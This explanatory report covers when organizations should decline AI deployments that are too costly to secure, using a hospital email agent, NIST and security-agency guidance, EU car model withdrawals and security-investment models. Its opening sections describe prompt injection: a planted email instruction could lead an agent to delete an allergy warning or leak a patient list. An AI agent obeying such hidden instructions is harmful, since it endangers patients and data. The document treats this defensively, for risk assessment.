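# When organizations should decline an AI deployment because securing it is unaffordable

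## What does it mean for an AI system to be too expensive to secure?

An AI system is too expensive to secure when the organization that would run it cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts without spending or giving up more than it is able or willing to. Security means keeping outsiders from stealing the data the system handles or using the system for their own ends. It requires software and staff, and it also slows work and means leaving some features switched off. If securing the system is too expensive, the organization can run it anyway and live with the risk, or it can decline, which means deciding against the deployment or withdrawing one already running.

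A vendor might offer a hospital an AI agent, which is an AI system that can act through software tools as well as produce text. The agent would read the hospital's incoming email and update patient records when, for example, a patient sends a new address, an outside clinic discontinues a drug, or a referring doctor reports an allergy. Clerks do this work now. To take it over, the agent would need access to the mailbox and permission to change the records. An agent's authority consists of the data it can reach and the actions it may take.

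Anyone can email the hospital, which exposes its AI agent to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. A message that looks like a routine referral could lead the agent to delete an allergy warning or send a stranger a list of patients. Analysts usually express such a danger as an expected loss, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 2% chance per year of $5 million in damage is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Some of the damage would not appear in the hospital's accounts because it would be external harm, meaning damage that falls on people outside the organization that made the decision. For example, a patient allergic to penicillin could be given it because the warning was deleted from her record.

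*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, closely fits this case. It illustrates prompt injection with a phishing email to an email-monitoring agent, and overly broad permissions with an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the limit for individuals after an incident of unintended agent behavior. Patient records are sensitive, so a hospital that followed this advice strictly would turn the vendor down without calculating the cost of security. But the advice is not binding, and the same agencies tell organizations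 to fit agents into their existing approach to risk, so the hospital still has to decide whether to accept the deployment.

### The four responses to a risk

Risk managers commonly distinguish four things an organization can do about a risk. For the hospital they would look like this:

- Reduce it. The hospital pays for safeguards, such as a clerk who approves each change or software that limits which fields the agent can edit.
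- Transfer it. The hospital buys insurance, or signs a contract under which the vendor pays for certain losses.
- Accept it. The hospital runs the agent in the knowledge that an attack may succeed.
- Avoid it. The hospital does without the agent, and the clerks carry on.

Safeguards rarely remove a risk altogether, and the risk that remains after they are in place is called residual risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term and notes that residual risk directly affects end users and communities. Insurance may cover the hospital's legal bills, but it makes an attack no less likely and the patient no safer. Once the hospital has bought all the safeguards and insurance it is going to buy, it must either accept the remaining risk or avoid it by declining the deployment.

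*Managing Information Security Risk* (Ross, NIST SP 800-39), NIST's general guidance on the subject, covers risk to individuals and other organizations as well as to the organization itself. It lists five responses to risk, because it treats sharing a risk and transferring it as separate responses, and it ties the choice among them to risk tolerance. An organization's risk appetite is the kind and amount of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims, and its risk tolerance is the measurable limit that applies this appetite to a particular activity. Accepting a risk is appropriate when it lies within the tolerance, and avoiding it may be appropriate when it exceeds the tolerance. In the worked example, an organization plans to connect two networks, finds the risk unacceptable, and concludes that effective safeguards are not practical in the circumstances. It gives up the connection,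 and staff carry the data across by hand on storage devices, a manual process like that of the hospital's clerks.

The limit is somewhat flexible. Ross allows an organization to accept substantially greater risk when its mission is compelling enough, as when federal agencies share very sensitive information with first responders to stop a terrorist attack. Ross also acknowledges that mitigation uses up limited resources and can quickly stop being cost-effective, while avoidance may mean giving up benefits the organization regards as necessary.

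### Three meanings of "unaffordable"

A manager who says the hospital cannot afford to secure the agent might mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Security may cost more than the deployment is worth. Suppose the agent would save $300,000 a year in clerical time, but the safeguards that bring its risk within tolerance, mainly people who check its changes, cost $400,000. Even if the hospital has the money, spending it would leave the hospital worse off than not deploying the agent. A larger budget would not change that, but cheaper safeguards or a more valuable use for the agent could. The agent's value also depends on what else the hospital could do, including changing its current process. The six agencies suggest that organizations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead of automating them.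 For example, the hospital could drop a form that nobody needs if that form generates half the emails.

Security may instead be worth its cost but still unaffordable. In this case, the agent would save $2 million a year, and the safeguards cost $1.5 million, most of it for a security team that works nights. A large hospital group would pay for them, but a small rural hospital with a fixed budget and no security staff could not, however good the return. NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organizations may face different challenges from large ones, depending on their capabilities and resources. An organization with enough money in total can also be unable to fund the safeguards if other activities face graver risks and have a better claim on the money. The remedies are ways to fund the safeguards or lower their cost, such as a grant, a security service shared by several hospitals,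 or a vendor that builds the safeguards into its product. Declining may be right for this hospital this year, but it means giving up a worthwhile deployment, so the temptation to go ahead without the safeguards is probably strongest in this kind of case.

Some security is unavailable at any price. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this case in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Current large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems that such agents run on, do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. He thinks it very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection, and he warns buyers about products whose sellers claim to stop it. Organizations can lower the odds of an attack and limit the damage. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining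 risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". His judgment applies to current technology, and he calls mitigation a vibrant area of research, so a hospital that declines for this reason has reason to reconsider later.

Whether an AI system can be secured at any price depends on how much risk the organization will tolerate and how much authority the system has. A hospital that would accept an occasional wrong address might be able to buy enough security for an agent that edits only addresses, but might find nothing on the market good enough for one that edits allergy records.

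The hospital will often not know which of these situations it is in. To find out, it would have to estimate the residual risk under each set of safeguards, but the six agencies say that methods for testing agents are so immature that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. Without an estimate, the hospital cannot claim that the agent is too dangerous or that it is within tolerance, and it would need to make the second claim to justify accepting the risk.

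### Delaying, narrowing and withdrawing

A hospital that delays keeps the project open while it waits for something specific, such as the next budget, a better safeguard, or the results of a trial elsewhere. Delay suits an obstacle that is likely to pass. It needs a date or a condition, because an open-ended delay is in effect a refusal that nobody has taken responsibility for.

Narrowing the scope means running the system with less authority. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a language model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger who emails the hospital isn't allowed to edit patient records, so under this rule an agent that reads the email shouldn't be allowed to either. The agent could still usefully sort the mail and draft changes for a clerk to enter, but the hospital would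 then have declined the product on offer and taken a more limited one. Both the savings and the security costs would be smaller, so the hospital would have to compare them again.

The six agencies recommend combining narrowing with delay, so that organizations begin with restricted access and low autonomy, expand both in phases as evaluation supports it, and pull back after failures. Under this plan, the hospital would make a series of smaller deployment decisions instead of one large one, and it could decline any expansion of the agent's authority.

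Withdrawing a system means declining it after it has been deployed. The reasons may be the same as for an initial refusal, but by then the hospital has paid for the integration, the clerks may have moved to other jobs, and the agent may have altered thousands of records that somebody must check. The agencies therefore advise organizations planning a deployment to put reversibility ahead of efficiency gains. NIST holds that where an AI system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. The hospital can stop safely only if someone still knows how to update the records by hand. The stop NIST describes is a suspension, though it may become permanent.

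### Developers and deployers

The vendor is a developer, which builds an AI model or product and decides whether to release it. The hospital is a deployer, which decides whether to use the system in its own work or services. *Manage*, a companion to NIST's AI guidance, covers both decisions with a single determination of whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. NIST describes formally weighing an AI system's risks against its benefits as standard practice, and notes that AI may not be the right solution for a given task.

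The two parties bring different knowledge to that question. According to NIST, developers often don't know how customers may use a system, while deployers may not realize that their use carries risks the developer did not consider. They may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods. In the example, the hospital knows that a wrong entry in the allergy field can kill a patient, and the vendor knows how often its agent followed planted instructions in testing.

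They also control different safeguards. The six agencies direct their advice on design mainly to developers, and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. A developer can train a model to resist attack and build in points where a human must approve an action. The hospital decides which mailbox the agent reads and what it may change.

Developers and deployers also bear the cost of security differently. A developer that spends $10 million on a safeguard and sells to a thousand hospitals needs to recover $10,000 from each, so it may easily afford protection that no single hospital could. A developer's refusal also affects more organizations, because it withholds the product from every deployer, including those that could have used it safely, whereas a hospital's refusal affects its own patients and staff and leaves other hospitals free to buy. A developer that does release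 the product has to consider harm it will never see, since the patients at risk are its customers' patients.

### A formal refusal: US federal authorization

US federal agencies already follow a procedure that lets an official refuse a system because of its risk. The procedure is set out in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), known as SP 800-37, which a circular from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to use. Other organizations can choose whether to use it. The framework covers information systems in general and predates AI agents.

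The decision belongs to a senior manager, the authorizing official. The system's owner first assembles a package that contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on how well the controls work, and a plan for correcting the deficiencies they found. The official analyzes the package with the agency's senior security officer and determines the risk, taking the agency's risk tolerance into account. The official then chooses a response, which may include having the owner fix some deficiencies first. Finally, the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may not delegate that decision. The official must balance security against the agency's mission and business needs, and must consider risk to individuals and other organizations as well as to the agency.

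Under NIST's conditions, an official denies authorization if the risk is unacceptable and the agency cannot take immediate steps to reduce it to an acceptable level. A new system then stays out of operation, and if the system is already running, the agency halts all activity on it. The official also has milder options that correspond to narrowing, such as an authorization that lasts only for a short test or one that limits the number of users or the functions available. After a denial, the official works with the owner on a revised plan to correct the deficiencies, so the denial may only delay the deployment. The official can also rescind an authorization, for example if the owner has not maintained effective monitoring of the system.

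When one agency wants to use a system that another has already authorized, it can rely on the existing package instead of doing its own full assessment. Its own official still reviews the package and decides whether to issue an "authorization to use", and may first ask the provider for more controls or add some at the agency's expense. The customer agency remains accountable for the risk to its operations and to other people, whatever the provider concluded. A deployer is in much the same position when a developer has declared its product safe to release.

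The conditions for denial do not mention cost, but cost helps determine which steps the agency can take. An official who finds the risk unacceptable has the same grounds to refuse whether the Veterans Affairs hospital cannot pay for a safeguard or nobody has invented one yet, because no immediate step is available in either case.

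## Which products and operations have been given up because securing them cost too much?

In 2023 and 2024, Volkswagen and Porsche withdrew several popular cars from the European Union. Both said that adapting the cars to new cybersecurity rules would have cost too much, a reason companies seldom give in public. The cars were not AI systems, but their makers, like the hospital and its vendor, had to decide whether a product was worth the cost of securing it.

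### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The rule behind the withdrawals is UN Regulation 155, which took effect internationally in January 2021. In the EU, it applied to newly approved types of car from July 2022 and to existing types from 7 July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British body that approves vehicles. Between those dates, a manufacturer could keep selling an older model without complying.

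*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a manufacturer first to obtain a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, the processes by which it finds, assesses, tests and monitors risks. The manufacturer must then carry out an exhaustive risk assessment for each type of car, using a list of threats that includes tampered software updates, stolen cryptographic keys and falsified brake settings. It must build in proportionate protections, test them, and equip the car to detect attacks and supply data for investigating them. The approval authority examines the documents and tests a sample car. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has left an identified risk unprotected or has tested too little.

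After the sale, the manufacturer has to monitor cars on the road and report to the authority at least once a year. Its management system must also cover the time from the end of production until no car of that type is still running. A company that adapts an old model for one more year of sales may therefore have to monitor those cars for a decade or two.

Nobody can go back and certify a design process that finished years ago, so the regulation makes some allowance for older cars. For types first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer may do the risk assessment retrospectively. If it can show that it could not have developed the car under a certified system, it may show instead that it gave cybersecurity adequate consideration at the time. Where one of the listed protections is technically infeasible, it may substitute another. The regulation has no matching exception for a protection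 that is feasible but expensive, though the word "proportionate" probably leaves some room to argue about cost.

So a maker could in principle keep an old model on sale by paying for the work. It is hard to judge how much the allowance would have helped any particular car. A company whose engineers had given little thought to hackers in the early 2000s might have struggled to show "adequate" consideration, however much it spent.

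A carmaker could not simply accept the risk and keep selling the car. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle under the EU's law on vehicle approval, according to the European Parliament's summary. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reported the same maximum for breaches of the cybersecurity rule. Porsche had sold 20,117 Macans in Europe in 2023 by the time of that article, so the maximum fine on a similar number of cars would have been about €600 million. The fine probably mattered less than the bar on registration, which would have kept EU customers from putting new non-compliant cars on the road after the deadline. All About Industries' *New EU rules make popular cars disappear*, a report from the German news agency dpa, explains that manufacturers had to build, deliver and register any such car before then.

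### Volkswagen's Up and Transporter

Volkswagen had built the Up, a small city car with a petrol or an electric motor, since 2011. In October 2023 it confirmed that production would end that quarter. Thomas Schäfer, who ran the Volkswagen brand, told dpa that keeping the car would have meant fitting a completely new electronics architecture. "That would be too expensive," he said, as translated in newmobility.news' *Volkswagen Up! bows out* (2023).

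The company gave up few sales relative to its size. Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2023* records production of 38,420 Ups that year, up from 33,317 in 2022 but less than 1% of the brand's output. But the withdrawal left the larger Polo as the smallest Volkswagen, and a successor below the planned electric ID.2 was reportedly not due until 2026 or 2027. Hogg (2024), in *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models*, suggested that Chinese manufacturers such as BYD might win the Up's buyers.

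Schäfer's statement is direct evidence that cost counted against the Up, but he presented the rule as one reason among others. The timing also raises a doubt about the rule's role. In May 2022, more than a year after Regulation 155 came into force, Hildegard Wortmann, then the group's sales director, said that Volkswagen would build the electric version until the end of 2025. Volkswagen's public statements don't show whether it intended to adapt the car and changed its mind after learning the cost, or whether its view of the car's prospects worsened for other reasons.

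The Transporter T6.1, a van, was a much bigger product for its division. The commercial vehicles pages of the same *Annual Report 2023* show 81,535 Transporters built in 2023, about a fifth of the division's production and 21% more than the year before. Its design was also older than the Up's, derived from a van launched in 2003.

In *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, 2024), Wiebke Fastenrath, a spokeswoman for the division, said that compliance would have required "very high investments" in a platform that Volkswagen was about to discontinue. The company did not make them because the van had little time left and successors were already on the market. Of all the carmakers' explanations, hers comes closest to stating the calculation. The cost of security was fixed, and Volkswagen could have recovered it only from the vans it had yet to sell.

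Volkswagen also said that it could have sold the T6.1 for years to come, according to heise online's *VW Transporter and Caravelle T7*, which adds that retrofitting would no longer have been worthwhile. That is consistent with a "short remaining life" if the phrase described the company's plans rather than customers' interest. Those plans were well advanced, since fleet.ie's *New Volkswagen Transporter will be available with turbodiesel, plug-in hybrid and electric* describes a replacement developed with Ford and due in 2025. Fastenrath's remark that successors were already on sale therefore cannot have covered the whole range. Volkswagen evidently chose to go some months without a direct replacement rather than pay for the conversion.

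Shortly before production stopped, the division's sales chief, Krause, told Automobilwoche that demand for the T6.1 was extremely high and that Volkswagen had given it priority in the factories. Part of that demand may have come from customers hurrying to buy before the deadline, which would make the final months a poor guide to what the van could have earned afterwards.

### Porsche's Macan, Boxster and Cayman

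Porsche decided to stop selling the petrol Macan, which it had sold since 2014, in the EU. The car was by far its best-selling model in the first ten months of 2023, according to *Porsche Will Reportedly Stop Selling The Gas Macan In Most Of Europe* (2023). Porsche told Autocar that the "main reason" was the EU's General Safety Regulation, which brings in the cybersecurity requirements, and that it would not convert the Macan's platform to comply. A spokesman told dpa that the changeover would be too costly, and that Porsche could not have allowed for the requirements when it developed the car because nobody yet knew what they would be, according to Carsifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023).

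Porsche kept selling the petrol Macan outside the EU. The company expected to offer it in Britain throughout 2024, and the factory in Leipzig kept building it for export. The figures below are worldwide deliveries from Porsche's results for 2024, Volkswagen Group's *Porsche delivers 279,449 sports cars to customers in 2025*, and Carscoops' *Porsche Ends Gas Macan Production In July With No Successor For Years* (2026). The 2024 figure for the petrol car includes deliveries to EU customers before the deadline.

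| Period | Petrol Macan | Electric Macan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 64,517 | 18,278 |
| 2025 | 38,961 | 45,367 |
| January to June 2026 | 19,695 | 15,620 |

Porsche delivered more than 58,000 petrol Macans in the eighteen months from January 2025, after it had stopped selling the car in the EU. These deliveries are the best available evidence of why it stopped. The car was still worth making, and Porsche was willing to sell it with its existing electronics wherever the law allowed. EU law made security a condition of sale, and Porsche judged that converting the car to comply was not worth the cost. Without that rule, it would presumably have kept selling the same car there.

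The exported cars are not necessarily dangerous, because much of Regulation 155 concerns processes and documents, and a reasonably well-protected car could fail for lack of them. But people in Britain could still buy the cars, with whatever residual risk the old electronics carried, after people in Germany no longer could.

It is difficult to isolate how many European sales Porsche lost because of the EU's cybersecurity regulations. Its deliveries rose in 2024, by 11% in Germany and 8% in the rest of Europe, even though the petrol Macan left the EU market halfway through the year. In 2025 they fell by 16% in Germany and 13% in the rest of Europe, or about 15,400 cars in total. Porsche lists supply gaps in the Macan and the 718 "due to EU cybersecurity regulations" among the causes. In an earlier statement covering the first nine months of 2025, it also cited the comparison with an unusually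 strong 2024. The regulations account for some of the 15,400, but Porsche has not said how many. Some customers who would have chosen a petrol Macan will also have bought the electric one instead, so Porsche kept them as customers.

The 718, the sports car sold as the Boxster and the Cayman, is a similar case with weaker evidence. Porsche stopped taking EU orders for the petrol versions but kept building them for export. Worldwide deliveries were 23,670 in 2024 and 18,612 in 2025, and production ended in October 2025. In its delivery reports, Porsche links the car's limited availability in Europe to the cybersecurity rules, but its published explanation about the cost of conversion concerned the Macan. Porsche had also planned to launch electric successors in 2025, so the petrol 718 was already near the end of its production.

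Porsche's electric strategy is also the main rival explanation for the Macan. The company intended the electric Macan to replace the petrol one. It had planned to sell both in Germany for a time, dpa reported, but software problems delayed the electric car by two years and eliminated the overlap. Deliveries of the electric model began only at the end of September 2024, almost three months after the deadline. In late 2023 Porsche expected to stop building the petrol car altogether at the end of 2025, so a conversion would have extended its EU sales by roughly eighteen months.

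The forecast behind that plan was wrong. Oliver Blume, Porsche's former chief executive, said of the decision not to develop another combustion-engine Macan, "We were wrong about the Macan" (Padeanu, *Porsche: 'We Were Wrong' About Axing An Important Gas Model*, 2026). He also said he would make the same choice again on the data he had then. His successor, Michael Leiters, has confirmed a new combustion model for 2028 (Potter, *Porsche Says Not Anti EV*, 2026). EU customers will by then have gone about four years without one.

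Blume's admission matters to the security decision because the value of the conversion depended on the same forecast. If Porsche had expected petrol cars to sell well for longer, it would have counted on more years to recover the cost, and might have planned to keep the old platform longer. An organization can estimate the cost of security correctly and still be wrong to decline because it has undervalued the product.

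### How expensive was compliance?

Neither company has published a figure. The dpa report cites "millions" in extra effort per vehicle type. In July 2024, the market research firm S&P Global Mobility estimated the cost of adapting two existing cars with older electronics, one from the smallest class and a larger premium model. It found that the cost could easily exceed $1 million even for the small car. The firm concluded that withdrawing cars that sell in low volumes or are near the end of their lives "makes perfect sense".

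Those numbers look small beside the sales involved. Spread over one year's production of the Up, $1 million comes to $26 a car, and an illustrative $50 million would come to about $1,300. The Volkswagen brand made an operating profit of €3.5 billion in 2023, so it plainly had the money, but securing the car would have cost more than the product was worth to the company.

The work could have been "too expensive" despite S&P's estimate in the low millions, because that figure is a minimum and a completely new electronics architecture of the kind Schäfer described could have cost far more. Older cars spread their electronics across many separate control units, whereas newer designs use central computers whose chips have built-in security functions. Switching to the newer design means redesigning much of the car. Organizational work adds to the cost, including the security operations centers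 that some manufacturers run themselves.

The sales figures may also overstate the benefit. The decision depends on the profit from additional sales, excluding those that would otherwise have gone to another of the company's models. If most disappointed Macan buyers were going to buy an electric Macan instead, the conversion was worth little to Porsche even at a modest price. The companies have not disclosed their margins on these cars or their estimates of such switching, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

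Other manufacturers paid to comply, or had already done so. S&P noted that carmakers could not drop all their older platforms and would have to pay to make them comply, especially high-volume platforms with several years left to run. Mercedes-Benz told Kaufmann that the rules did not affect its range because all its architectures met the requirements. Whether a manufacturer withdrew a model or paid to make it comply seems to have depended largely on the age of the design and the number of cars still to be sold.

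### Models whose makers denied the connection

At about the same time, Audi also discontinued the TT and the R8, Renault the electric Zoe, and Mercedes-Benz an old two-seat Smart. News reports attributed these withdrawals to the cybersecurity rules too, but all three manufacturers told dpa that the rules had nothing to do with it and that the cars had reached the end of their life cycles.

The accounts conflict most sharply over Audi. S&P checked nine models that the press had linked to the regulation and concluded that it had specifically affected five: the Macan, Boxster, Cayman, TT and R8. Audi's spokesperson said the company would deliver the last R8 in mid-June 2024 so that the buyer could register it before the deadline. The rule therefore influenced the schedule, but Audi might have ended the R8 without it, and dpa concluded that the car had no future in any case.

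Neither Volkswagen model is among S&P's five, even though Volkswagen blamed the cost of compliance for both. S&P also described the Macan as the only car that a manufacturer had officially retired because of the regulation. It relied on its own production forecasters and did not explain why it left the Volkswagens out. Schäfer's and Fastenrath's statements deserve more weight on motive than an outside classification. Still, the disagreement is a reason to treat the Up as a weaker case than the Macan, since Schäfer himself named the rule as only one factor.

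The evidence that a car was dropped because of the cost of securing it is strongest for the petrol Macan, because the company said so and kept selling the car where the rule didn't apply. The Transporter has the next strongest evidence, which rests on Fastenrath's explanation. The Up and the 718 were already expected to end, and cost probably made that happen sooner. The Zoe and the Smart do not belong on the list without better evidence, and the Audis are doubtful.

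### What the withdrawn cars had in common

An outside rule forced each of these decisions. Volkswagen and Porsche announced that the law would soon require protections they did not want to pay for, not that they had studied the risk of hacking and found it intolerable. A hacked car can injure its driver and other people on the road, and much of that damage is external harm. The regulation made the manufacturer pay for prevention or leave the market. Some laws also require organizations to stop using certain AI systems, but the hospital in the earlier example faces no such requirement when it considers the email agent.

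The car models were also old, so few sales remained to cover the cost of security. The developer of a new AI agent, by contrast, can build in protections from the start and spread their cost over years of sales. The cars are a closer comparison for an organization that wants to connect an AI agent to an ageing records system, because much of the expense may come from the old system.

Most of the cars had a substitute that was available or coming. Porsche could offer the electric Macan and Volkswagen the Ford-based Transporter, which reduced what each company lost by withdrawing the older model. The Up is a partial exception, because Volkswagen had nothing else as small. The hospital's clerks are likewise a substitute for the agent, so the hospital loses less by declining it.

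These conditions make the cars a limited precedent. Large companies gave up the last years of established products under legal compulsion, so the cars are not an example of a company voluntarily declining a promising new product because it had worked out that security would cost too much.

Such refusals may well happen without leaving a public record. Porsche had to explain the Macan's disappearance from EU showrooms because customers and journalists noticed it. If a carmaker dropped a design in 2021 because it would not have passed the 2022 requirements for new types, it had no reason to tell anyone. A hospital that turns down a vendor after an internal meeting has no reason to either. AI developers, however, have occasionally announced that they were holding back a model. Spending on compliance is also poorly recorded, because a manufacturer that adapts an old car to the rules without announcing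 it gets no press coverage. Nobody can therefore say what share of affected models their makers gave up.

When companies do explain a withdrawal publicly, they have an interest in which reason they give. A company that was retiring an old product anyway may blame a regulation. A carmaker may instead say that a model has reached the end of its life cycle, since admitting that it could not meet a security standard might worry its owners.

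## How can an organization calculate whether a deployment is worth the cost of securing it?

Volkswagen and Porsche never published the calculations behind their withdrawals, but economists have worked out what such a calculation should include. An organization starts with its expected loss, which it can reduce by spending on security. The deployment is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the sum of the security spending and the remaining expected loss.

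Most of this work assumes the organization is risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between a 50% chance of losing $10 million and a certain loss of $5 million. That assumption is reasonable if the organization can absorb the loss, but not if the loss would bankrupt it.

### How much security is worth buying

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or strategic plan. Krutilla et al. (2021) call this model foundational in research on the costs and benefits of reducing cybersecurity risks.

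Gordon and Loeb's model starts with the damage a breach would do, the probability that someone attempts one, and the probability that an attempt succeeds, which they call the vulnerability, v. They assume a firm can reduce only the vulnerability. The damage multiplied by the probability of an attempt is the potential loss, L, so the expected loss before any additional spending is v × L.

The firm then spends z on security, which lowers the probability that an attempt succeeds from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar lowers this probability, but by less than the one before, and that no finite amount brings it to zero. At the hospital, limiting which fields the agent can edit might stop most attacks cheaply, while a security team working nights might catch only a few more at much greater expense.

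The net benefit of the spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending as long as the next dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb tried two classes of formula for the probability S. In the first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, and in the second, S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both classes, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss, and it is often much less. When β is 1 in the first class, it never exceeds 25%.

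The two classes lead to different advice about very vulnerable information. In the first, the best amount to spend on security rises with vulnerability. In the second, it rises and then falls back to zero, because protection becomes too ineffective to be worth buying. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one particular value of α, security is worth paying for only when the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its business units. So many people could leak the news that the monitoring needed for even mild secrecy might cost too much.

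That company already has the secret, so it can only accept the risk. An organization considering a new AI system can also decline to deploy it.

### How far to trust the 37% limit

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that the limit holds beyond the two original classes, whenever each additional dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before, or a smaller percentage. This is roughly what happens when a firm buys independent safeguards in order of value for money, and each one cuts the probability of a breach by some fraction.

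The proof also shows how much expected loss remains when the optimal spending reaches the 37% limit. Let r be the optimal spending divided by the expected loss that remains after it. Under Lelarge's condition, the spending is at most r × e^(−r) of the original expected loss, and that expression peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when r is 1. At that point the remaining expected loss equals the spending, so security and losses together cost the firm about 74% of what it would have expected to lose with no additional protection.

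Under other assumptions, the best spending can exceed the limit. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart considerably from the original conditions. Willemson builds his own counterexamples from a threat that enough money can remove completely. With some smoothing, they satisfy every condition that Gordon and Loeb set, and the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. When he drops one requirement about the smoothness of the curve, it can approach 100%.

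In the simplest case, each dollar spent on security removes the same amount of risk until none is left. If the expected loss is $5 million and eliminating the threat costs $4.9 million, each dollar prevents slightly more than a dollar of expected loss, so the firm should spend the full $4.9 million.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends the original model with an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. A risk-neutral defender may then rationally invest as much as the entire potential loss, and a small change in the system's initial vulnerability can switch the best policy from "all in" to "none". The investment calculated with the original model is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability.

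Gordon and Loeb pointed out that their result assumes no new fixed costs. A fixed cost raises the share of the expected loss that a firm should spend, and a large enough one makes any spending uneconomic. The cost of converting the Transporter or the Macan was mostly fixed, so the 37% limit would have been of little use to Volkswagen and Porsche.

The limit is therefore a poor rule for setting a budget. Willemson observes that nobody has given a reason to think any real defense follows either of the two original formulas. The decision to refuse a deployment depends on the total cost of its security and losses, not on the limit.

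### When the calculation favors declining

Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't include the option of declining a deployment, but adding it is simple. For each possible level of security spending, the organization adds the spending to the loss it would still expect. It should decline the deployment if the benefit is smaller than the lowest of these totals.

Suppose the probability of a breach is 0.5/(1 + z), where z is security spending in millions of dollars, and a breach would cost $10 million. The probability formula belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first class. The total expected cost in millions of dollars is z + 5/(1 + z), which is lowest when 1 + z equals the square root of 5.

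| Security spending | Probability of a breach | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| $0.50 million | 33% | $3.33 million | $3.83 million |
| $1.00 million | 25% | $2.50 million | $3.50 million |
| $1.24 million | 22% | $2.24 million | $3.47 million |
| $2.00 million | 17% | $1.67 million | $3.67 million |
| $4.00 million | 10% | $1.00 million | $5.00 million |

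The first million dollars of security spending cuts the expected loss by $2.5 million, but the second cuts it by only $0.83 million, less than the amount spent. The total cost is lowest when the organization spends about $1.24 million on security. That spending plus the remaining expected loss comes to about $3.47 million, so the organization should decline any deployment worth less than that.

A deployment is worth securing only if its benefit exceeds the security budget plus the expected loss that remains with the safeguards in place. A deployment worth $2 million looks affordable if its benefit is compared only with the $1.24 million security budget, but on average it would lose the organization $1.47 million. A manager who instead compared the benefit with the expected loss before any protection, which is $5 million, would reject a deployment worth $4 million, although with the right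 safeguards it would earn $0.53 million.

A good return on security spending does not justify going ahead with a deployment. Spending $1.24 million on security reduces expected losses by $2.76 million regardless of what the deployment is worth, and declining the deployment would avoid all of the expected losses.

The benefit in this comparison is the value the deployment adds over the best alternative, such as keeping the hospital's clerks, minus its ordinary running costs. It covers the same period as the losses. Safeguards often come in packages rather than at every possible price, so the hospital can calculate the sum for each package and choose the package with the lowest.

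The calculation can also include a risk that no safeguard removes. Suppose that 10 of the 50 percentage points come from a kind of prompt injection that nothing on the market stops. Spending affects only the other 40 points, so the best budget falls to $1 million, and the deployment must be worth at least $4 million. The organization should therefore refuse more deployments and spend less on security, because additional spending would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile.

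### Choi's model of AI deployment

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm inherits its vulnerability and its potential loss. With an AI agent, both depend partly on what the firm decides. An agent that reads more mailboxes and edits more records gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, therefore has the firm choose how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. The model uses five quantities:

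- α is deployment, meaning how widely the firm uses AI. It is an index and can exceed 1.
- d is security spending on such things as monitoring and incident response.
- θ is the capability of the AI system.
- μ is the firm's readiness, meaning how well its processes and staff allow it to benefit from AI.
- λ is the loss index, which measures how severe a breach would be given the barriers the firm has already built between its systems.

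The firm chooses α and d and takes the rest as given. Its profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − (α/(α + d)) × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit of using AI. The second is the cost of reorganizing work around it, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. The last is the security budget. If breaches cost nothing, the firm would deploy θ + μ.

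Choi includes capability in both the benefit and the damage, assuming that firms get more value from a more capable system by giving it more authority, and that their controls haven't improved enough to limit what an attacker could do with that authority. Choi doesn't claim that a better model is harmful in itself.

Choi solves for security first. When λθ is 1 or less, spending on defense prevents less loss than it costs, so the firm spends nothing. Above 1, the best budget is:

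d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

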